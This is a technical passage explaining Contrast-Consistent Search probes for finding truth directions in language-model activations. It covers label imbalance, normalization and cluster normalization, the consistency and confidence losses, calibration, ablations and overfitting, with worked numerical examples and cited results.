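| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A mild imbalance does little damage. But when 90% of the answers are "yes" (π = 0.9), the variance due to truth falls to 36% of its value on balanced data, so another feature is more likely to stand out. Most questions also end up very close to the boundary between "yes" and "no". If positions vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe that has found the right direction classifies 98% of questions correctly on balanced data but only 69% at π = 0.9, where answering "yes" every time would get 90%. The probe's bias term cannot move the boundary back, because it cancels when the two texts are compared.

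If the correct answer to every question is "yes", normalization makes the truth coordinate zero everywhere, leaving no variation along the truth direction for a probe to detect. The coordinate is exactly zero only when truth contributes the same amount to every text. If it contributes 0.2 to one x⁺, 1 to another and 1.8 to a third, subtracting the mean leaves −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Some variation then remains, but it reflects how strongly the model represents each statement as true.

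Angsten and Hays tested the effect in August 2023 in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Using some of the models and datasets from the original study, they removed examples with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen imbalance. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the imbalance grew. The decline was milder on RTE, and on some datasets CCS was surprisingly robust. They also made a small artificial dataset in which a third of the x⁺ texts were true. Subtracting the means pushed one kind of pair across the boundary, which limited accuracy to 66.7% even along the correct direction.

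The fall in AUROC is the more worrying result. Subtracting the means shifts all displacements by the same vector, so it does not change how a fixed direction ranks the questions. A misplaced boundary would lower accuracy without changing that ranking. The lower AUROC therefore suggests that CCS was also finding worse directions.

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues trained CCS probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%, and measured how well the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Training on correct solutions alone made CCS significantly worse, as the arithmetic predicts, but training on incorrect solutions alone did no harm and may even have helped. This may be because Llama 3.1 8B represented some wrong solutions as much more clearly wrong than others, which would have left variation along the truth direction.

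The test with computer commands is closer to a realistic use, since most of the commands available for training a security monitor are likely to be harmless. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 75% was a probe trained on labeled, simple comparisons between numbers. It reached 87% on Llama 3.1 70B without training on any of the command data.

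Balancing the dataset would solve the problem, but it requires knowing which questions have the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their data using the correct labels, so their experiments relied partly on labels, although the loss did not use them. Random placement or negation can balance the data without labels where the format permits it. Canavan and colleagues suggest prompting the model for rough labels and using them to resample the data, but add that this could fail if the prompted answers follow some feature other than truth.

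### What the label word can leave behind

An early critic of CCS objected in December 2022 that a probe might still detect the label word after normalization. For example, a feature might be 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but with the wrong sign 10% of the time. Its mean on x⁺ is 0.8. Subtracting that mean leaves 0.2 for nine texts in ten and −1.8 for the tenth, so its sign still gives the correct label word 90% of the time. A neural network could do better by combining several such features in a majority vote.

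These are the same numbers as for truth at π = 0.9, so after centering, a label feature with occasional errors looks like truth in an imbalanced dataset.

Whether this feature gives a low loss depends on how the errors are distributed across pairs. If both texts in a pair always have the wrong sign together, a weight of 20 gives every pair one probability of at least 0.98 and another of at most 0.02. The loss is then almost zero, and the probe answers "yes" to 90% of the questions. If the errors are independent, exactly one text has the wrong sign in 18% of the pairs, so both texts get high probabilities or both get low ones. The same weight then gives a loss of about 0.26, slightly worse than always outputting 0.5.

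Centering also shrinks the feature, which keeps about 4% of its variance when 1% of pairs have errors. This reduction may not be enough if the label word's contribution was large before centering. A feature of size 4 with matched errors in 2% of pairs has a variance of 1.25 after centering, compared with 1 for truth in the balanced example. Farquhar and colleagues also describe normalization as removing the label word's contribution only partly.

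Burns replied to the critic that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find odd features of this kind. The published results support him where accuracy is high. A probe that answered "yes" to 90% of questions whatever their content would score about 50% on a balanced test, far below the 94% that CCS reached on Amazon reviews with DeBERTa. Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others with different label words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that relied on the words "positive" and "negative" would be unlikely to transfer this well. Neither result is strong evidence about the datasets and models where CCS scores between 50% and 60%.

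Roger's experiments give another reason to expect mean subtraction to work well on real activations. He took datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate, computed the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts, and removed the component of each activation along that difference. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%, so nearly all the linearly readable information about truth in these activations lay along that one direction. If the same holds for the label word, matching the means should leave little information about the word for a linear probe to use.

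Commenters on Roger's post note that this isn't mathematically guaranteed. A few extreme values can pull the mean away from most of the data, so a classifier can still beat chance even when the means match. One suggests that something like a median would be more suitable, but a median would be dangerous for CCS. If 60% of the answers are "yes", the median truth coordinate of x⁺ is +1, and subtracting it puts all of those questions exactly on the boundary.

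A histogram of θ·d over the training pairs is a useful check. A large clump just on one side of zero with a small group far out on the other suggests a leftover label feature or imbalanced answers. One can tell these causes apart by running the probe, with the training means, on a few dozen easy questions in the same template, half with the answer "yes". A probe that tracks truth should rank the "yes" questions above the "no" questions, even if its boundary is in the wrong place.

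### Cluster normalization

Templates are easy to normalize separately because the dataset's builder knows which pair came from which template. Other groups can cause the same problem without being marked in the dataset. Suppose half of the prompts, chosen at random, end in "banana" and the other half in "shed". Although the extra word is the same in both texts of a pair, it may not cancel in the displacement, because it can change how much the label word contributes, just as the template did. Subtracting pooled means then leaves a residue that separates the two groups.

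Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to find such groups automatically:

1. Extract the activations of both texts in each pair as usual.
2. Average the two activations. Contributions with opposite signs in x⁺ and x⁻, such as truth and the label word, should cancel, leaving what the two texts share.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which does not need to know the number of clusters in advance, and set the minimum cluster size to five.
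4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for x⁺ and x⁻.
5. Train CCS on the result.

In the two-template example, suppose the wording also adds 5 to a third coordinate in both texts of template A and subtracts 5 from it in both texts of template B. The pair averages are then 5 for template A and −5 for template B on that coordinate, and zero on the other two. The algorithm separates the templates without template labels, and step 4 removes the residue.

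The main experiments used layer 24 of Mistral-7B, with 50 probes for each setting. Two experiments added a distraction to film reviews, either a random word at the end or the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The others asked about claims that often mislead people and varied only the instructions in the prompt. The table gives mean accuracy in percent before and after cluster normalization. Its PCA column covers the cruder method that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS.

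| Experiment | CCS | PCA | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| Claims, instructions to be literal | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| Claims, answers by a professor | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalization helped a great deal when there was a distraction to remove and made almost no difference otherwise. When the distraction was random words, it also helped on most of the other five models. The gains were smaller on average when the distraction was Alice's opinion, and on Phi-2 cluster normalization made the probes worse.

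Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they tried the method on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two answers at random. The kind of distraction may explain the difference. "Banana" and "shed" divide the prompts into two groups, and so do "positive" and "negative" in Alice's opinion. The professor's answer was usually a different number in each problem, which makes it much harder for a clustering algorithm to group the prompts by the answer the professor endorsed.

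The method also assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and their average may well reflect whether the review is favorable. If the algorithm put favorable and unfavorable reviews in separate clusters, every question in a cluster would have the same answer, and normalization would remove the information about truth, as it does at π = 1.

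Answers therefore have to be balanced within every group that gets its own means, including each template. Small groups can be unbalanced even when the whole dataset is balanced. Five randomly chosen pairs have a 6% chance of all sharing the same answer, and subtracting their own means leaves, on average, only 80% of the variance due to truth.

### Which means to use on new data

A trained probe works only on suitably normalized activations, so the means and scales should be saved with its weights. Which normalization is suitable depends on what has changed since training.

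| New data | Means to subtract |
|---|---|
| Held-out questions, same template | Training means |
| One question at a time, same template | Training means |
| Mostly one answer, same template | Means from a balanced set in that template |
| New template or label words | New means for that template |
| New dataset | New means for each of its templates |

Splitting the data before computing the means keeps the activations of held-out questions from influencing their own normalization. A single question can't be normalized with its own means, because subtracting each activation from itself leaves zero for both texts.

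Normalizing a new template with an old template's means fails because it subtracts the wrong amount. When a probe is trained on template A, the label coordinate is zero after normalization, so the loss does not depend on that coordinate's weight. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its random starting value. Suppose this value is 1 and the weight on truth is also 1. Applying A's means to template B puts the label coordinate at 2 − 4 = −2 for x⁺ and at 2 for x⁻. The x⁺ texts then score −1 or −3 and the x⁻ texts score 1 or 3, so the probe answers "no" to every question in B.

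Computing new means requires a batch of unlabeled questions with roughly balanced answers. In a random sample of n questions from a balanced population, chance imbalance shifts each mean by about 1/√n of truth's effect on a single activation, which is 0.2 of that effect for 25 questions and 0.1 for 100. Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately in their transfer tests, and the target datasets were balanced, so those results show how well a probe transfers under favorable conditions. Laurito and colleagues also normalize the test data in the ordinary way, with its own means, even when they used cluster normalization in training, because a pair from a new dataset may not belong to any cluster found in training.

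If most of the new questions have the same answer and no balanced batch exists, one can write easy questions in the new template, half with the answer "yes", and compute the means from those. Their subject matter need not closely match that of the new questions, because whatever the two texts of a pair share cancels in μ⁺ − μ⁻. If both groups use the same scale, this difference is the only part of the means that affects the probe's yes-or-no answers. This method uses a few labels, but only for questions whose answers nobody disputes.

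## The loss, term by term

Training adjusts θ and b to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. From here on, x⁺ and x⁻ in a formula stand for a pair's two normalized activations, and p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that the probe gives them. Burns and colleagues add two terms for each pair:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The training loss is the average of this sum over all pairs.

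### What each term permits

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency loss is zero in the first row, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would minimize it. The confidence loss is zero at (0, 0), where the probe assigns probability 0 to both a statement and its negation. Both terms are zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

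Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. This interpretation works only when the consistency loss is also present, because the confidence loss alone is zero for (0, 0.5), which leaves one statement undecided.

The two terms also work together during training. In a simplified example, the probabilities start at 0.55 and 0.50 and can move freely. The confidence loss acts only on the smaller one and pushes it down. Once it has fallen to 0.30, the sum is 0.85, and the consistency loss pushes both probabilities up. The confidence loss still pushes harder on the smaller one, so it keeps falling while the larger one rises. In a real probe, all pairs share the same θ and b, so a change that lowers the loss for one pair can raise it for another.

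Recording the two terms separately is useful because very different situations can produce the same sum. An average loss of 0.05 could mean that every pair looks like (0.9, 0.2), or that 95% of pairs are perfect and the probe gives both texts a probability of 0 in the other 5%. If the consistency loss is near zero and the confidence loss is near 0.25, the outputs are all close to one half.

### Consistency in a linear probe

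For a linear probe, the consistency loss has a simple geometric meaning. The sigmoid satisfies 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), so the two probabilities sum to one exactly when

θ·x⁺ + b = −(θ·x⁻ + b)

The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane perpendicular to θ. When the equation holds, x⁺ and x⁻ are either on opposite sides of this hyperplane at equal distances from it, or both on it. Schouten and colleagues note that the length of θ then affects only how confident the probe is.

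Rearranging the equation gives θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = −2b. After normalization both groups have a mean of zero, so the left side averages to zero over the training pairs. A probe that is perfectly consistent on all of them must therefore have b = 0, so Schouten and Bloem can leave out the bias without excluding any perfectly consistent probe.

We can also write the two scores using the pair's midpoint, m = (x⁺ + x⁻)/2, and its displacement, d = x⁺ − x⁻:

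score of x⁺ = (θ·m + b) + θ·d/2

score of x⁻ = (θ·m + b) − θ·d/2

The consistency loss is zero when the midpoint's score, θ·m + b, is zero. For the confidence loss to be small as well, θ·d has to be far from zero, either positive or negative.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) describes CCS as a trade-off between these two quantities. The trade-off comes from the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. If θ·d is 2 and the midpoint's score is 0, the two scores are 1 and −1 and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the midpoint's score is 4, the same displacement gives scores of 5 and 3 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so the probe classifies both texts as true.

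*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses a softmax layer instead of a consistency loss. The softmax forces the outputs to sum to one, so they cannot be inconsistent.

### The answer depends only on the displacement

The final average, p̃ = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ·d > 0. The two scores above differ by θ·d, so comparing them cancels both the midpoint and the bias.

A natural guess is that CCS works by finding a plane with true texts on one side and false texts on the other. Fry and colleagues show that it doesn't need one. Here are two questions for which such a plane does not exist along θ:

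| Right answer | Score of x⁺ | Score of x⁻ | θ·d | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| no | −3 | −1 | −2 | no |

The true texts score 3 and −1, and the false ones score 1 and −3. No threshold separates them, because the true text at −1 scores below the false text at 1. But the true text scores higher within each pair, so both answers are right. Accuracy is therefore perfect, even though the average loss is about 0.74, roughly three times that of a probe that always outputs 0.5.

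Fry and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations from T5-base on BoolQ. They plotted each text's position along the direction CCS found, and the line where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. The plot covers only one model and one dataset, but the algebra applies to any linear probe.

*What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* shows that inconsistent pairs can be common on new questions. In Burns and colleagues' histogram of p̃ for UnifiedQA on COPA, most values were close to 0 or 1, but the histogram used training data. When Roger repeated the analysis on test data, a bump appeared around 0.5, because the probe often accepted both answers or rejected both. The probe still usually gave the right answer the higher probability.

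An output of p̃ = 0.5 can thus come from different pairs (p⁺, p⁻), for example (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.95). The first pair assigns even odds to each statement, while the second assigns high probability to both, even though they contradict each other. Saving p⁺ and p⁻ as well as p̃ distinguishes these cases.

### Why longer weight vectors lower the loss

Multiplying θ and b by 2 doubles every score without changing any of the answers, but it changes the loss. The table shows what happens to one pair as θ and b are multiplied by larger numbers.

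| Multiplier | Scores | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1 | 0.953, 0.269 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 6, −2 | 0.998, 0.119 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 15, −5 | 1.000, 0.007 | 0.00009 |

This pair is not perfectly consistent, since 3 and −1 are at different distances from zero. A longer θ still brings the loss close to zero, because the sigmoid maps 15 to almost 1 and −5 to almost 0. With short weights, a low loss requires the two texts to be roughly equally far from the plane, but with very long weights they only have to be on opposite sides.

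If some θ and b put the two members of every training pair on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the loss has no minimum at any finite length of θ, because multiplying θ and b by a larger number always brings the loss closer to zero. This is common when there are fewer training pairs than coordinates in the activation. Training then stops only because it reaches its step limit. Burns and colleagues started from a random θ of length 1 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01, so the final length of θ partly depends on those choices.

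Pairs whose texts both fall on the same side of the probe's boundary limit this growth. A pair with scores of 3 and 1 has a loss of 1.00, and multiplying its scores by 5 raises the loss to 1.97. As the weights grow, the loss on such a pair approaches 2 if both scores are positive and 1 if both are negative. If 5% of the training pairs have two positive scores and another 5% have two negative scores, the average loss approaches 0.15 even when every other pair has a loss near zero.

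Overly long weights do the most damage on new questions, which have more of these same-side pairs than the training data does. Roger sometimes found test losses above 0.2, which a probe can reach by giving every text the same probability. Removing weight decay made the test loss much worse and accuracy somewhat worse, even though weight decay at these settings shrinks the weights by only 0.01% per step.

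One remedy is to fix the length of θ. Schouten and Bloem removed directions in which the training data did not vary, then trained a version of CCS restricted to vectors of length 1. On five datasets, its mean accuracy was within a point of ordinary CCS's, so the growth in length seems to contribute little to accuracy.

### Why the outputs are not calibrated

Probabilities are calibrated if statements that get 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. The CCS loss does not encourage calibration. When the two outputs for a pair are on opposite sides of 0.5, the loss falls as they become more extreme, whether or not the answers are right. The length of θ determines how extreme the outputs are.

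Fry and colleagues trained probes on UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, using the same BoolQ questions, and compared histograms of the outputs. The encoder probe looked far more confident, but its accuracy was 52%, close to guessing. The decoder probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, but its accuracy was 98%, so choosing between the two by confidence would have selected the worse probe.

Small displacements along θ are enough to explain how answers can be accurate when the probabilities are near 0.5. If the scores are 0.05 and −0.05, the probabilities are 0.512 and 0.488, and the answer is right as long as the higher probability belongs to the true text. The encoder probe had a different problem, which was that CCS had become confident about something other than which text was true. The information was available in the encoder activations, since a probe trained on them with labels reached 89%.

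Fry and colleagues suggest not treating the outputs as probabilities. For ranking questions from the clearest "yes" to the clearest "no", θ·d is more useful than p̃ because it doesn't depend on the midpoint or flatten out at large values. Converting θ·d to a calibrated probability requires labeled questions to measure how often each score is right.

Schouten and colleagues rescaled their probes without labels so that the outputs of different methods had the same variance on a common set of statements. This lets us compare how strongly each method responds to a change in the text, but an output of 0.8 still doesn't mean that a statement has an 80% chance of being true.

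### The downward bias and its correction

The original confidence loss looks only for probabilities near 0. It therefore treats some pairs differently from their mirror images, which we get by replacing each probability p with 1 − p. Farquhar and colleagues call this a downward bias and see no reason to want it. Their symmetric confidence loss takes the smallest of four numbers:

symmetric confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

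The table compares the total loss, including the consistency term, for three pairs and their mirror images.

| Sum above one | Original loss | Mirror image | Original loss | Symmetric loss of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.40 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The original loss is lower each time for the pair whose probabilities sum to less than one. If a probe must give every text the same output, the original loss is lowest when that output is 0.4, and the symmetric loss is lowest at both 0.4 and 0.6.

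In a linear probe, the easiest way to lower both probabilities is to make the bias b negative. For a pair with scores of 2 and −2, the original loss is 0.0142 at b = 0 and 0.0117 at b = −0.2. The symmetric loss is 0.0117 at both b = −0.2 and b = 0.2. It therefore no longer favors low outputs over high ones, but b = 0 still doesn't minimize it.

This shift changes no answers if the rest of the probe is fixed, but it could still affect the answers indirectly because training adjusts θ and b together. The symmetric version is the better default because it gives a probe and its reversed copy (−θ and −b) exactly the same loss. Under the original version, the formula itself can give one of them a slightly lower loss, which might be mistaken for evidence about which side means "true". Loss values from the two versions are not directly comparable.

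### Removing one term at a time

Burns and colleagues say that both terms are necessary because each has its own useless solution. Schouten and Bloem tested this by training probes with only one term, on five datasets where ordinary CCS had done well. They used the answer-word activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, 30 random seeds per dataset, the symmetric confidence loss and no bias.

Schouten and Bloem also tried to repair the consistency loss. Without the confidence loss, a probe can reach the useless 0.5 solution if its weights shrink to zero or if θ points in a direction in which the training activations don't vary (the null space). They blocked the first by fixing the length of θ at 1 and the second by removing the null space from the data. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

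| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, both routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 |

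Removing the consistency loss does little harm on four of the five datasets, though results vary more between seeds. Removing the confidence loss lowers accuracy to between 60% and 70%, which is not much better than no training. Probes with random weights averaged 64% in Fry and colleagues' experiments, which used other models and a partly different set of datasets.

The most surprising result is in the last column, where blocking both routes made no difference to accuracy on average. Blocking only one route did not help much either, with a best result of 77% on the cities dataset. If the confidence loss only kept the probe away from 0.5, blocking both routes should have restored most of the accuracy, so it must have some other effect as well.

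Schouten and Bloem's ablation doesn't show that the consistency loss can be deleted from the original code, because their probes had no bias. Omitting the bias removes the useless solution that the confidence loss would otherwise have. With a bias, setting b to −10 and θ to zero gives every text a probability of about 0.00005, which makes the confidence loss practically zero. Without a bias, the scores of the normalized x⁺ texts average to zero, so they can't all be strongly negative. The ablation is therefore compatible with Burns and colleagues' claim.

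### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss steers θ toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. To give a text a probability near 0 or 1, the probe needs a score far from zero. If the length of θ is fixed, θ must point along a direction in which the activations lie far from zero. Because normalization has centered the activations, those are the directions of high variance.

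They checked this on IMDB by measuring how much of θ lay within the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. When probes were trained only for consistency, almost none of θ lay there. Adding the confidence loss increased the share. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, which is very high for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

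The consistency loss fails on its own because a direction with almost no variance can satisfy it. In such a direction, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair sum to about one regardless of what the texts mean. Blocking the null space excludes only directions with exactly zero variance, so many low-variance directions remain.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) should be small relative to the size of the scores themselves. One way to measure this is to divide the squared sum by the sum of the two squared scores:

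(θ·x⁺ + θ·x⁻)² / [(θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)²]

For a whole dataset, one adds up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. The ratio is 0 if the two scores are always exact opposites, about 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always identical. Multiplying θ by any number leaves it unchanged. Here are three possible directions, with the scores of a single pair:

| Direction | Scores | Sum | Difference | Ratio |
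|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Truth | 3, −2.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Content that both texts share | 20, 13 | 33 | 7 | 1.9 |

Selecting only for a small sum gives the nearly flat direction. Selecting only for a large difference gives the shared-content direction, since 20 and 13 are further apart than 3 and −2.6. The ratio of the two identifies the truth direction, the only one in which the scores have opposite signs.

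The problem in the third row occurs in practice. At the answer word, classifying along the direction in which the displacements vary most gives 87% to 100% accuracy on the five datasets, so almost any preference for high variance would have worked in the ablation. At the period, the same method gets only 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons, while CCS gets 99%, 93% and 91%. Schouten and Bloem attribute the failures to directions with high overall variance. The consistency loss probably matters more at the period than the ablation suggests, since it penalizes directions in which both texts score high or both score low.

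Other experiments also support giving variance more weight. Fry and colleagues trained probes with an adjustable balance between large displacements and small midpoint scores. On the BoolQ encoder activations where CCS got 52%, the best setting gave the midpoints no weight and reached 78%, but finding it required labels. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, reported in 2024 that, averaged over all layers, its variance term was important and its consistency term harmful. The effects were small, and the test instead measured how well probes transferred from truthful contexts to untruthful ones.

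Schouten and Bloem tested their explanation by choosing θ with the ratio alone, without the confidence loss or gradient descent. On the five datasets, at both token positions, the resulting probe scored within two points of the median CCS probe. This is good evidence that the ratio accounts for most of CCS's performance on these datasets.

The CCS loss only approximates this criterion, and it can be lower for a strong, uneven contrast than for a weak but perfectly consistent one. Suppose truth gives scores of 1 and −1, while another feature gives 4 and −2 for a θ of the same length. The ratio is lower for truth (0 versus 0.2), but the CCS loss is lower for the other feature (0.024 versus 0.072). If the other feature gave 4 and −4, its ratio would also be 0, and neither the ratio nor the loss would be lower for truth.

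## Probes that learn nothing: constant outputs and too few examples

The CCS loss can stall at a value that a probe can reach by giving every text the same output. It can also fall almost to zero because the activations have so many dimensions that a probe could fit nearly any set of answers. In either case, we can't tell from the loss whether the probe has learned anything about the questions.

### Constant outputs

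If a probe outputs the same probability k for every text, the original loss is

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

| k | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe with θ = 0 and b = −0.41 outputs 0.4 for every input, so it reaches a loss of 0.20 without using the activations.

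A falling loss is evidence of learning only once it drops below 0.20. Suppose a random starting θ gives scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the two texts in each pair get nearly the same score because they share most of their content. The average loss then starts at about 0.47, and training can bring it down to 0.20 just by shrinking the weights and lowering the bias.

Training usually stalls because the two activations in each pair are identical, as happens when the model had not yet processed the answer, or because the activations are so small that the weights can't grow enough before training ends. Software can hide the problem. In the hallucination benchmark by Li and colleagues, the CCS code returns a score of 0.5 if the probe was never fitted or a numerical error occurs. If that happens for every answer, the AUROC is 50%, which looks like an ordinary poor result.

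A loss near 0.20 or 0.25 is a warning that a probe may have learned nothing, but an accurate probe can have a loss in this range too. Any pair with two equal probabilities has a loss of at least 0.20, so a probe whose final averages all lie close to 0.5 can't have a loss much below that. The decoder probe of Fry and colleagues had such averages and was still 98% accurate on BoolQ.

### Why training moves away from the constant

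Near θ = 0 we can work out what the loss rewards. Take b = 0 and write z⁺ = θ·x⁺ and z⁻ = θ·x⁻ for the two scores. For small scores, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, so the two terms become

consistency loss ≈ (z⁺ + z⁻)²/16

confidence loss ≈ ¼ + ¼ min(z⁺, z⁻)

The consistency loss contains only squares of small numbers, so we can ignore it at first. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, and the distance between z⁺ and z⁻ is |θ·d|, where d is the displacement x⁺ − x⁻. After normalization, z⁺ and z⁻ each average to zero over the training pairs. This leaves

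average loss ≈ 0.25 − ⅛ × mean of |θ·d|

The loss therefore falls as the weights move away from the constant solution in any direction along which the pairs have some displacement, and for small steps it falls roughly in proportion to the step size. The same holds for other constants k, with the factor ⅛ replaced by k²(1 − k), which is 0.096 at k = 0.4. Training can stay at the constant only if all displacements are zero or something else keeps the weights small.

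The slope is steepest along the direction with the largest average displacement, which may not be the best direction once the weights have grown. Suppose every pair has a displacement of 2 or −2 along direction A, while along direction B half the pairs have a displacement of 5 or −5 and the rest have none. Each pair's midpoint is zero along both directions.

| Length of θ | Loss along A | Loss along B |
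|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.128 |

B is slightly better at first because its average displacement is larger, 2.5 compared with 2 for A. With a longer weight vector, A is better because B leaves half the pairs at 0.5.

Fry and colleagues also trained probes to maximize the mean of |θ·d| at a fixed length of θ, combined with a measure of how much |θ·d| varies between pairs. They used labels to choose the relative weight of the two terms. In four of their 20 combinations of activations and dataset, the chosen weight on the variation was zero, so the probe maximized exactly the quantity in the expansion.

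| Activations and dataset | Mean displacement (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 79 | 52 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, AG News | 53 | 53 |
| DeBERTa, BoolQ | 81 | 66 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 77 | 50 |

In all four cases, the two methods' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.20 or less. CCS ended up far from the direction that is steepest at the start, with no benefit. The comparison favors the simpler method, though, because the cases where it appears on its own were selected using labels.

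The symmetric confidence loss changes the expansion. At b = 0, the smallest of its four numbers is ½ − ¼ max(|z⁺|, |z⁻|), and the larger of two absolute values is half the absolute sum plus half the absolute difference. The result is

average symmetric loss ≈ 0.25 − ⅛ × mean of |θ·d| − ⅛ × mean of |θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)|

The last term rewards content that both texts share. It disappears if the bias has already moved the outputs to around 0.4 or 0.6, but Schouten and Bloem trained without a bias, so the term applies to their probes. This fits their finding that probes trained only for confidence tend toward the direction of highest overall variance.

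As the scores grow, the consistency loss starts to penalize content shared by both texts in a pair. A probe that uses only this content reaches its lowest loss, 0.20, by giving 0.4 to both texts in some pairs and 0.6 to both in the rest. Its outputs vary from question to question, so a histogram of p⁺ looks normal, even though both answers to each question get the same probability. The average of |p⁺ − p⁻| is zero for both this probe and one with a truly constant output, so it can be used to detect either.

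### Enough dimensions to fit any answers

A probe can also reach a very low training loss without learning anything. With n training pairs, the normalized x⁺ activations sum to zero, so the first n − 1 determine the last, and the same holds for x⁻. The 2n activations therefore span at most 2n − 2 dimensions. Assume that no other linear relation holds among them and that the activation space has at least 2n − 2 dimensions. Then for any scores where the x⁺ scores sum to zero and the x⁻ scores also sum to zero, some θ produces them.

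We can pick any labeling of the questions, right or wrong, with m answers of "yes" and n − m of "no". We give x⁺ a score of n − m for each "yes" and −m for each "no", and give x⁻ the opposite score. Both sets of scores sum to zero, because m(n − m) − (n − m)m = 0, so a suitable θ exists. Every pair is perfectly consistent, and multiplying θ by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as we want.

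The argument fails only when m is 0 or n, because normalization rules out the always-yes and always-no solutions. The other 2ⁿ − 2 labelings all fit.

With three pairs, four dimensions are enough. Let the normalized activations be

x₁⁺ = (1, 0, 0, 0)  x₂⁺ = (0, 1, 0, 0)  x₃⁺ = (−1, −1, 0, 0)

x₁⁻ = (0, 0, 1, 0)  x₂⁻ = (0, 0, 0, 1)  x₃⁻ = (0, 0, −1, −1)

| Labeling | θ | Scores of x⁺ | Scores of x⁻ |
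|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1, 1, −2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| yes, no, yes | (1, −2, −1, 2) | 1, −2, 1 | −1, 2, −1 |
| no, yes, yes | (−2, 1, 2, −1) | −2, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 |

Reversing each θ gives the other three labelings. Multiplying any of the six vectors by 5 gives an average loss of 0.00003. If the right answers are "yes, yes, no", the first probe gets all three right and the other two in the table get one right each, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

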